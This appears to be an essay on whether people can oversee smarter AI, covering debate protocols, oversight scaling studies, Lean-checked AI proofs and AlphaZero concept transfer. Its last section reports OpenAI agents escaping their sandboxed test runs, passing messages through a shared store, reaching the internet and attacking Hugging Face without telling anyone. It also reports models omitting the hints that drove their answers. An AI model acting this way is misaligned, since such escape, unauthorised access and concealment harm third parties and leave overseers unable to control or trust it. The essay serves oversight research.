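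Computer scientists describe this difference with two classes of question. P contains the questions a computer can answer quickly, and NP contains those whose proposed answers it can check quickly. ("Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size.) Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved it. The gap may be narrower than they thought. The Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. That hypothesis is a related assumption about how fast any program could solve one problem in NP.

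Some claims about sudoku are much harder to check, such as the claim that a puzzle has no solution, because the solver has no completed grid to show. She may have ruled out every possibility, but the record of her work could be too long for anyone to read. A smarter agent would often make claims like this. "This is the cheapest safe design" is also a claim about every other design, so no single example can establish it.

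### One payment out of 1,024

A judge can sometimes check a very long claim with the help of a second expert who disputes it. Suppose a charity made 1,024 payments last year, and its treasurer says they came to £51,300. A rival accountant has added them up too and says this is wrong. The judge has the ledger but only enough time to read one entry, so she asks them to do the following:

1. The treasurer states the total of the first 512 payments and the total of the last 512. The judge checks that the two figures add up to £51,300.
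2. The rival says which of the two figures is wrong.
3. The treasurer splits that half into two quarters, the rival picks one, and they carry on in the same way.

The disputed range shrinks to 512 payments, then 256, and after ten rounds it contains only one. The treasurer says payment 734 was for £140. The judge opens the ledger and finds £40.

The rival could have caught the treasurer however he spread his error, because two correct figures can't add up to an incorrect total. In every round at least one of the treasurer's figures is wrong, and the rival can find it by adding up the payments. If the treasurer's total had been right, he could have given correct figures throughout, and the ledger entry would have matched his last figure. Either way, the judge does ten additions and reads one entry. A million payments would take 20 rounds, and a billion would take 30.

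*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems in much the same way. Two systems argue against each other, a human decides which gave more true and useful information, and training rewards the winner. After training, a system can answer questions without a debate.

They used complexity theory to work out how much a judge could gain from debate. A judge who simply checks an AI system's answer x to a question q can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) is yes", where H is her verdict. These questions make up the class NP. If an opponent then replies with y, she can settle "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) is yes". Each further reply adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of replies can grow with the size of the question, debate can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer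 can answer with limited memory but unlimited time. Perfect play at Go is in this class if the game has a limit on turns.

Go also illustrates the idea without any theory. A novice can't tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human, is a good one. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play its best reply, and the two copies can keep playing until the game ends and the novice counts the score.

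The judge also needs to look at very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that any question a debate can settle can be settled by a debate in which the number of checks grows only as the logarithm of the question's size, as in the charity example. This extends the halving trick to a very wide range of questions.

Debate depends on a record that neither side can alter. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters can't usefully argue over how a coin landed if neither can show the coin. Debate also depends on a rival who can find the error and wants to expose it. The PSPACE theorem guarantees such a rival by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. For real debaters, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show where it holds.

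The judge in the first experiment in "AI safety via debate" was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels. Neither debater could lie about a pixel's colour, so the experiment tested how well debate brings out evidence but barely tested how well it exposes false arguments.

### A flaw that nobody can find

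The rival accountant could always find the wrong half because adding up 512 numbers is easy. In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described a problem that can arise when the flaw is hard to find, now called the obfuscated arguments problem.

Take a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number isn't prime, but does not reveal its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. A dishonest debater, Alice, claims that the number is prime. She divides all the possible factors up to its square root into 100 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, knows from the test that one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which. If he challenges the wrong one, Alice wins, even though both debaters know that she is lying. (A judge who knew the test could run it herself. The example stands for cases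 where she has no such short cut.)

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task from finding the flaw to estimating the probability that each of Alice's smaller claims is true. Alice must then pick an estimate she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither of them knows which range contains the factor, Bob gives each claim a 1% chance of being false. Alice can only pick one at random, and Bob's estimate for it is probably off by one percentage point. Her reward is proportional to his error, so she gets almost nothing. If she uses the same trick in the next round, his error shrinks to about a hundredth of a percentage point.

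An honest Alice can win if she can divide her argument into smaller claims, all of which she can answer correctly, and if the argument is stable. An argument is stable when small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. Formally, if each smaller claim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε probability of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small.

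Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. Up to a sixth of all the studies could be flawed without changing the majority finding, and the researchers calculate a ρ of 4 for this case. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 1,000. Even if each step is 99.9% likely to be right and the errors are independent, the whole chain has only a 37% chance of being right.

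A dishonest Alice can't gain from an unstable argument, but an honest one may lose with it, so when the method errs, it tends to reject true claims. Its guarantee also weakens as arguments get deeper. If the debaters split the argument d times, an honest Alice's average reward is guaranteed to be at least 1/ρ^(d+1). With ρ at 4 and five splits, that minimum is 1/4,096. Bob's estimates must be accurate enough that a dishonest Alice can't earn as much by exploiting his errors. Making his estimates ten times more accurate can take a hundred times as much computing.

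The first version of this work had an error in its main theorem because its authors, who specialize in how to check arguments, had defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later joined them found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is from July 2026.

### How real judges do

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a weaker mind can check a stronger one as the gap between them grows. Language models played four games in which a "Guard" tries to see through a "Houdini". In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects a program in which Houdini has hidden a fault that only a particular input triggers. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly eliminating them. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company. In Debate, the Guard judges between two debaters.

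They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini whose general ability was 400 Elo points higher, a gap at which the stronger of two chess players would expect to score about ten points in eleven games. The estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. A Debate judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. The estimates were lower for larger gaps.

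These figures already account for help from models of intermediate strength. A trusted model can check a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next, but every step has to succeed. If each step works 90% of the time, a chain of five works only 59% of the time.

The figures are extrapolated from lines fitted to simple games, and the Houdinis deceived only because their prompts told them to. Some of the decline may also not be due to better deception. In Backdoor Code, the stronger models were more likely to write a fault that worked, but their working faults were no harder to spot. The results are decent evidence that a wider capability gap makes oversight harder, but they can't reliably predict how often oversight would fail outside such games.

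Earlier work was more encouraging. Burns and colleagues (2023) showed that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform the weaker model, and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges who couldn't see a text that the debaters could quote. But the judges benefited partly because the debaters found evidence for them, so the result doesn't show that a judge can check a difficult argument.

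Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, hid nothing from the judge. A strong model wrote a program or solved a visual logic puzzle and argued for its answer. Another copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the answer, and a weaker model gave the verdict. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models they tried, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference in the other two pairs.

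The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested its objections instead of summarising them. This pattern is plausible but not established, because it rests on only five pairs. Later rounds of argument added nothing, although in theory the method's power comes from having many rounds. This may be because a critic can often refute a short program with one input that makes it fail, and the judge can work through that input without help.

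*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested having two models work through their disagreement together instead of debating it. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but slightly lowered stronger judges' accuracy. The method may work better when the judge is much weaker than the models, provided that the two models don't agree on something false.

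Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge AI debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people for five versions of the experiment, on ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, and arranged for about half to start with a false general belief about their subject. Those who read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. Those who questioned a single copy arguing for one answer, right or wrong, went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

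The improvement is smaller than it looks because the debate group started below 50%, so dropping their opinions and guessing would have taken them about halfway to their final score. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers, giving more weight to the confident ones, accuracy rose to 65.3%. Among weaker AI judges, debate helped some models and harmed others.

A debater can also exploit people's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges who relied on inconsistencies in the debaters' stories chose the biased debater in 2 of 8 cases, while the other judges did so in 119 of 188. Looking for contradictions seems a sensible defence, but eight cases are too few to show how well it works.

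Training models on debates may have benefits that don't show up in a single verdict. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), it makes them less likely to earn rewards without doing the intended task. But Carro and colleagues also cite a study in which models trained this way learned to exploit the judge.

### Proofs that nobody has followed

People or AI systems can write a mathematical proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones, no matter who wrote it or how persuasive it sounds.

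On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely written. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, and that a typical result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. OpenAI had been more careful in August, when it released ten results with complete Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) noted that these did not use "sorry", which marks a step in Lean as unproved.

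OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts less than a day after the October release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error in one also affected the other two. OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs without Lean checks to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

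Many of the manuscripts were hard to read. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the one about one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. If such a manuscript has a complete Lean proof, mathematicians can be confident of the theorem even if they can't follow the text, like the child who could check a forced checkmate but not follow the plan behind it.

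The best example is the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI published a solution in September, with a paper and a Lean proof. It said its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge reported that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians had spent a month trying to follow an argument in the paper that Lean had not checked.

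Lean also can't check whether a theorem is the one people wanted. In late October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical object. OpenAI described the result as part of another famous problem. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code. Peter Woit of Columbia University argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code proves existence only in a weak sense, which the official problem description explicitly excludes.

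Woit is a fierce critic of the release, but other people can test his objection without trusting him by comparing what the theorem states with what the problem asks for. Both are far shorter than the manuscript's 1,147 pages. Woit writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the physicists' own assessments mainly did something similar by confirming that the Lean code agreed with the claims made in words. A machine can check a proof that is too long for anyone to read, as long as people can still read the statement being proved.

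### What a proof about a pension plan leaves out

Suppose an AI system gives a government a plan for its pensions, with a Lean proof that the fund will never run out. The proof has to start from assumptions, perhaps that investments earn 4% a year and that the birth rate stays the same. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from these assumptions, but not that they are true.

A debate between two AI systems could examine the assumptions too. The debaters could try to narrow their dispute, as the treasurer and his rival did, from the fund's balance in 30 years to its balance in 15, and finally to what happens in a single year. Irving and colleagues describe this procedure for simulations, but say that it works only when each state completely determines the next. The pension dispute might depend on share prices in 2045, which the judge can't look up in a ledger, so she can only decide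 whose forecast seems better supported.

Some of the disagreement may be about values rather than facts. The judge might have to choose between cutting widows' pensions and raising young workers' contributions, and another judge could reasonably choose the opposite. How debaters phrase a fact can also influence her. "The fund has a nine in ten chance of paying everyone" sounds better than "the fund has a one in ten chance of failing", although both mean the same thing. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a debate can verify the right claim and still steer how the judge interprets it.

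Safety claims also tend to be unstable in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' sense. "Nothing in this plan will do serious harm" is false if a single clause does serious harm, so it is more like the chain of 1,000 steps than a claim about the majority of drug studies. If the opposing debater can find the bad clause, an ordinary debate will expose it. If neither debater can find it, the prover-estimator method keeps a dishonest debater from benefiting from the plan, but it may also reject harmless plans with the same structure.

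We have learned little about this from experiments so far. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for checking an AI's work step by step comes mainly from mathematics and code, while open-ended work by AI agents often has no steps with answers anyone can verify. Elasky and colleagues also leave open whether their critic would help outside code and logic.

### Decisive plans

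In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky argues that people could not safely rely on checking an AI's plan if it were powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous superintelligence. He reasons that a plan people could not have made themselves must use things they don't know about the world, so they can't work out everything it would do. He adds that people couldn't be sure of a plan even if it came from a hostile human who was only as clever as they were.

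The first part of this argument is too broad if it applies to everything a smarter agent produces. A sudoku solver may find a solution we couldn't, using only rules we know. OpenAI's model wrote proofs that mathematicians had failed to find, and Lean could check them using rules that mathematicians already accepted. But Yudkowsky is talking about actions, whose effects depend on facts about the world that may not appear in the plan.

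Yudkowsky's critics reply that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that it is much easier to compare two smartphones than to build a better one, and that the same holds for academic research and most jobs. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *AI safety via debate*, wrote the same year that checking work is far easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. He called Yudkowsky's claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident.

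Their examples are convincing about ordinary products, but buyers mostly judge a smartphone by using it, and engineers build a prototype to see whether it works. A plan that can be tried only once and can't be reversed can't be tested this way. Testing also reveals only the effects that people notice, and for decades nobody noticed that refrigerators were damaging the ozone layer. The makers of refrigerators weren't trying to hide that damage, but a hostile agent might try to hide the effects of its plan.

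Christiano's better answer is that people may not need a single decisive plan. AI systems could help in smaller ways, such as doing alignment research or demonstrating to governments that a particular system is dangerous. People could check much of this as they check other research, with repeatable experiments, and then use what they learned to check stronger systems. This resembles the series of trusted models that Engels and colleagues studied, and it has the same weakness, since a mistake at one stage can carry over to the next.

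People could also have a second superintelligence look for flaws in the plan. Yudkowsky expects this to fail once the systems are capable enough to coordinate, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge. In the treasurer example, the treasurer lost because his rival wanted him to lose. If both had been stealing from the charity, she would have agreed with his total, and the judge would not have opened the ledger.

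A cautious judge can still reject any plan she can't check. The harm this does depends on how many good plans she rejects and what happens without them. Conitzer's ants had a rule against any help they couldn't recognise, and they lost many colonies that a drug might have saved.

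## Can a smarter agent explain itself to us?

Unlike an owner scolding her dog, a superintelligence could tell people what it had done and why. But an explanation helps only if people can understand it and it is true.

Chess and Go players have been learning from much stronger machines for years, although those machines could only show them moves.

### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that human players lack. They then tried to teach these ideas to four top grandmasters, all of whom hold or have held a world championship title.

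When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible lines of play and settles on one. For each position along a line, its neural network produces long lists of numbers, with 16,384 numbers in each of the two layers that the researchers searched. They compared the numbers along the line AlphaZero chose with those along a worse line it had rejected, and looked for a set of weights v such that

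v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

z⁺ₜ is the list of numbers after t moves of the chosen line, z⁻ₜ is the list after t moves of the rejected one, and v · z is the sum of the numbers in a list after each is multiplied by its weight in v. If v tracked how much room White has on the board, for instance, the sum would be higher in lines that gave White more room. When a plan was meant to prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They preferred solutions with most weights at zero, because a concept should leave out whatever is irrelevant.

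This gave them many candidate concepts, but a lot of these were already familiar to players or useful in only one position. To find the teachable ones, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero for each concept, one that rarely chose the finished program's move in positions illustrating it. They trained this version on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared it with a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.

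They then checked whether the remaining concepts were new by trying to rebuild each one from patterns that human games produce in the network, and again from patterns that AlphaZero's own games produce. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 out of 1,000 candidates would survive both steps. The study can therefore show that people can learn some of a machine's knowledge, but not how much. It also doesn't show that the rest is beyond us, since many of the rejected candidates were probably noise.

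Each grandmaster first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's lines | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
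| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

Schut and colleagues report that the average gain was statistically significant, but they call the study a proof of concept because it had only four players. If the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to go up or down, the chance of at least eight going up would have been about 1 in 18. The study also had no comparison group. The AI students had learned more from well-chosen positions than from random ones, but no grandmaster studied random positions. So the four may have learned only that AlphaZero often plays strange moves, and started looking for them. The researchers accept this possibility, but point out that such strong players look for surprising moves anyway.

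One puzzle shows the difficulty the grandmasters faced. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further, so that Black would advance a pawn to drive it away, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king, although the detour looks like a waste of time. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally count as a loss of three points, and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, White would have had a losing position.

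The grandmaster who studied this concept had solved none of its first four puzzles, then solved two of the next four. The researchers loosely describe the concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, but admit it isn't clear what its puzzles have in common. The grandmaster learned to find some of the moves without anyone putting the idea into words.

### Imitation and understanding

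AlphaGo's most famous move, the 37th of its second game against Lee Sedol in March 2016, surprised both Lee and the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, the program had estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo could predict that people were very unlikely to play the move, but it couldn't explain to them why it was good.

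Professional Go players improved anyway. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) rated 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 by comparing them with the choices of KataGo, another superhuman program. The quality of human moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and the release of similar programs. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in their games. New moves had been 0.61 points worse than familiar ones on the study's quality index, but afterwards the difference was only about 0.09.

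To test whether players had simply memorised the machines' moves, Shin and colleagues set aside the 40% or so of human moves that matched KataGo's choice and found that the rest had improved too. Moves well after the 20th also got better, and by the 20th move 99% of games have reached a sequence nobody has played before. Players even responded better when an opponent had just departed from the machine's recommended line. Memorising can't easily explain these results, but they don't show that players knew the reasons for their moves, because good habits would have had the same effect.

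*Computers and chess masters* describes two further studies that suggest what the players learned from. In the first, Choi and colleagues found little change in the quality of play until a free program of the new kind came out in early 2017. Professionals had been able to study AlphaGo's games since March 2016, so asking a program about any position may have helped them more than watching one play. In the second, Go players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while their peers did. The soldiers may also have had less time to practise.

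Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, analysed 118,348 games going back to 1600 and found that AI had caused only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in how players open. But he looked mainly at the first two moves of each game, and most of what Shin's players learned would come later in the game.

Beheim also gives an example of players changing their minds without an explanation. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the century, criticised a fashionable eighth move in one opening. The move had a respectable record, but it soon disappeared from professional play. If players will drop a move because a great master criticises it, they may also adopt one because a machine plays it.

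An experiment can separate imitation from understanding by asking people what they think they are doing. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026), Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues had 1,155 people choose ten moves through a network where each link added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept losses early on to reach links worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid losses, and only one of the 600 participants in the all-human groups discovered this strategy. A program found it within five minutes by training on 1,000 networks.

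In 15 other groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were such programs. Players in each later generation saw the average scores of some players from the previous one, chose whom to learn from, and watched and copied that player's moves. In nine of the 15 groups, people were still using the strategy in the fifth generation, though the programs had played only in the first. When the researchers asked players to describe their approach, about 30% to 50% in each generation wrote that they accepted losses on purpose, an idea they had worked out from the moves without any explanation.

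That is encouraging, but the idea was easy. People already know about accepting a loss now for a gain later, as when they pay for a training course, but they missed the strategy because they disliked losses. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast this case with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can but has not yet given biologists new intuitions about them.

### New words for machine ideas

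The chess study avoided the problem of language by using puzzles. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people will need new words, because humans and machines divide the world into different concepts. These words would name human concepts that we want machines to learn and machine concepts that we need to learn. A useful word would apply in many situations but be precise enough to tell the listener something.

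In one demonstration, researchers created one new word that controlled the length of a language model's answers and another that made its answers more varied. This shows that people and a model can share a new word, but not that people can learn an idea only the model had, since people already had the ideas of length and variety.

There is some evidence that machines have concepts that humans lack. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) examined a neural network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. The deeper layers may be using concepts that humans lack, but the network may also have finished using the human ones by that stage.

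If a machine did have a concept that no existing words could define, it could still teach us a new word for it by pointing at examples, which is how children learn "red". One participant in an online discussion about whether an AI could explain itself objected that teaching a word this way might take too many examples, and imagined one that could only be taught with 10²⁰ recordings, each a thousand hours long. Watching them all would take about 800 million times the age of the universe. The grandmasters made some progress after seeing four examples of each concept. But the researchers had picked concepts that another AI could learn quickly, and the grandmasters were among the best players in the world. An amateur shown the same puzzles might learn nothing.

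### Is it the true explanation?

AlphaZero's lines at least showed what it would actually have played, but the reasons a language model gives for its answer may have had nothing to do with that answer.

People can also be wrong about why they made a choice. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Presumably they didn't know what had driven their choice and sincerely gave a reason that sounded sensible.

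Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often this reasoning leaves out what drove the answer. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a truthful explanation should mention it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a reader can't assume that a detailed explanation is complete.

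In a second experiment, they trained models on questions where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most versions of the experiment they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These models date from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The models could also easily use the hints without writing anything down. A problem with many steps might force a model to write out more of its actual reasoning, just as most people can add two small numbers in their heads but need paper for a tax return. Still, better models don't necessarily give explanations that are easier to check. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

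Sometimes an agent's real reasons don't matter. If a model produces a proof of a theorem, software can check the proof regardless of how the model found it. But people need to know an agent's real reasons to predict what it will do next. An agent that recommended a pension plan because it helps pensioners will treat the next plan differently from one that recommended it to please its makers.

The hint experiment suggests a way to test an explanation. Chen and colleagues changed one thing and checked whether the answer changed, rather than judging whether the reasoning sounded honest. If an explanation is true, someone who has heard it should be able to predict such changes.

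### Ranking possible futures

In another exchange in the same online discussion, one participant applied this idea to an AI's values, arguing that even a benevolent AI could no more explain its ethics to a very clever human than we could explain ours to a chimpanzee. The participant added that the AI might not even have anything that matched our words "ethics" and "goals".

A second participant proposed a test in which an AI explains its ethics to a person, then gives them thousand-word descriptions of several possible futures and asks them to rank the futures as it would. The participant expected people to do much better after the explanation than before, and didn't expect anything similar from a chimp. It wouldn't matter if the AI called its values "fleem", as long as people became better at predicting its choices.

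The test is easy to score. Six futures make 15 pairs, and somebody who guesses will put about half of them in the right order. If the woman got eight pairs right before the explanation and 13 after, she has learned something about what the AI wants.

The first participant doubted that an AI could write such descriptions, because human language might be too limited. A musician friend who came to the participant's doctoral defence recognised most of the words but understood almost nothing. Like McGinn, the participant saw no reason why minds should be limited in amoebas, fish and chimps but not in humans.

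Somebody else pointed out that the same series is also reason for optimism. A fish can't explain anything to an amoeba, but a person can get her dog to understand some of what she likes and dislikes. If more intelligent creatures are better at explaining themselves to less intelligent ones, a superintelligence should be very good at it. Both arguments extend a trend past the last known case, and we can't tell from either which trend would be stronger.

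The musician couldn't follow the thesis, but after a short conversation she could probably have predicted which results would please its author. Goals are often simpler than the work done to achieve them. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible could tell us its goal in one sentence, even if its plan for making them filled a library. A superintelligence's goals might not be this simple, but great intelligence doesn't by itself require complicated goals.

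Even a dog could pass a very easy version of the test. If its owner corrects it while it is chewing a shoe, it can learn that she prefers whole shoes to chewed ones, though it will never know what shoes cost. The grandmasters took a harder version by trying to predict AlphaZero's moves. Their final score of 47% is far better than guessing among the dozens of moves a chess position usually offers, but they still chose a different move from AlphaZero more than half the time.

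The woman can pass without understanding why the AI has its goals, just as a secretary can predict which meetings her boss will cancel without sharing his reasons.

The larger problem is that the AI both describes the futures and reports the ranking that the woman's is compared with. It could describe only futures that they would rank alike, or claim a ranking it doesn't intend to follow. Other people could write the descriptions instead and compare her ranking with what the AI does when it has a real choice. But they could safely give it only small choices, and would have to assume that it applied the same values to large ones.

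A description can also leave out what matters most. In the story of the monkey's paw, the father would have ranked a future described as "the family receives £200" highly, because the description doesn't mention his son's death. A thousand-word description can include more, but its author still has to know what the reader would care about.

Two futures might differ in a way humans have no concept for. Their descriptions would look much the same to the woman, and she could only guess which one the AI preferred. If the AI kept choosing consistently between such pairs while her guesses were no better than chance, she would at least learn that it cared about something its explanation had not conveyed.

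## How well have people traced what AI agents did?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had intended neither incident, so people had to work out afterwards what the agents had done and why, which is the third of the four tasks.

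Both cases were relatively easy versions of that task. The agents were good at breaking into computers but not far more intelligent than their investigators. They wrote out much of their planning in something close to English, and investigators found few signs that the agents were trying to deceive humans. If people had trouble with these cases, they would probably have more trouble with a superintelligence, but success here would be much weaker evidence that they could understand what a superintelligence did.

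### How OpenAI found out

The July agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a program through a particular flaw. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sealed environment, but they could all fetch software from a shared store. The agents found they could use the store to leave one another messages and reach the internet. From 11 to 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, which cut them off on the 13th and disclosed the attack on the 16th.

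OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. The rest of this account comes from a technical report OpenAI published that August. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity on the software store. Staff linked this to ExploitGym, but not to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of the credentials because its attacker had taken them. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's software store.

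Nine days after an attack on Hugging Face began, the company and OpenAI identified OpenAI's agents as the attacker, according to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. They did this by comparing OpenAI's list of the credentials its agents held with Hugging Face's list of the ones its attacker had taken.

They were also lucky. The activity that set off the alert on 19 July was aimed at OpenAI's own systems and had not contributed to the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there would have been no such alert, though Hugging Face might still have followed up on the address.

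OpenAI also had earlier warnings. Around 26 May one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders followed up another alert and found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A week later the agents' traffic brought the store down, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store and restarted the tests on 7 July, four days before the attack.

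The responders on 27 June traced the alert to the agents but went wrong at the fourth task, judging how much it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) instead says that OpenAI missed these warning signs and failed to act on them.

### Reconstructing what 1,200 agents did

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They describe the work in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

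The researchers had two main sources. The first was a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. After sorting these entries, the researchers had more than 70,000 messages and files from roughly 1,200 agents. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens (words or parts of words).

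The researchers traced messages back to the agents that wrote and read them. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. To see how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of that activity. A sample of 100 leaves a few percentage points of uncertainty.

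The researchers could read the agents' messages but did not always know what they meant. Agents often seemed to immediately understand messages that, to the researchers, lacked the necessary context. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models doing similar tasks. The researchers first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had handed out hundreds of assignments to others.

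No agent reported the attack to a human. The researchers found between three and six cases in which an agent even considered alerting someone.

### What the agents were after

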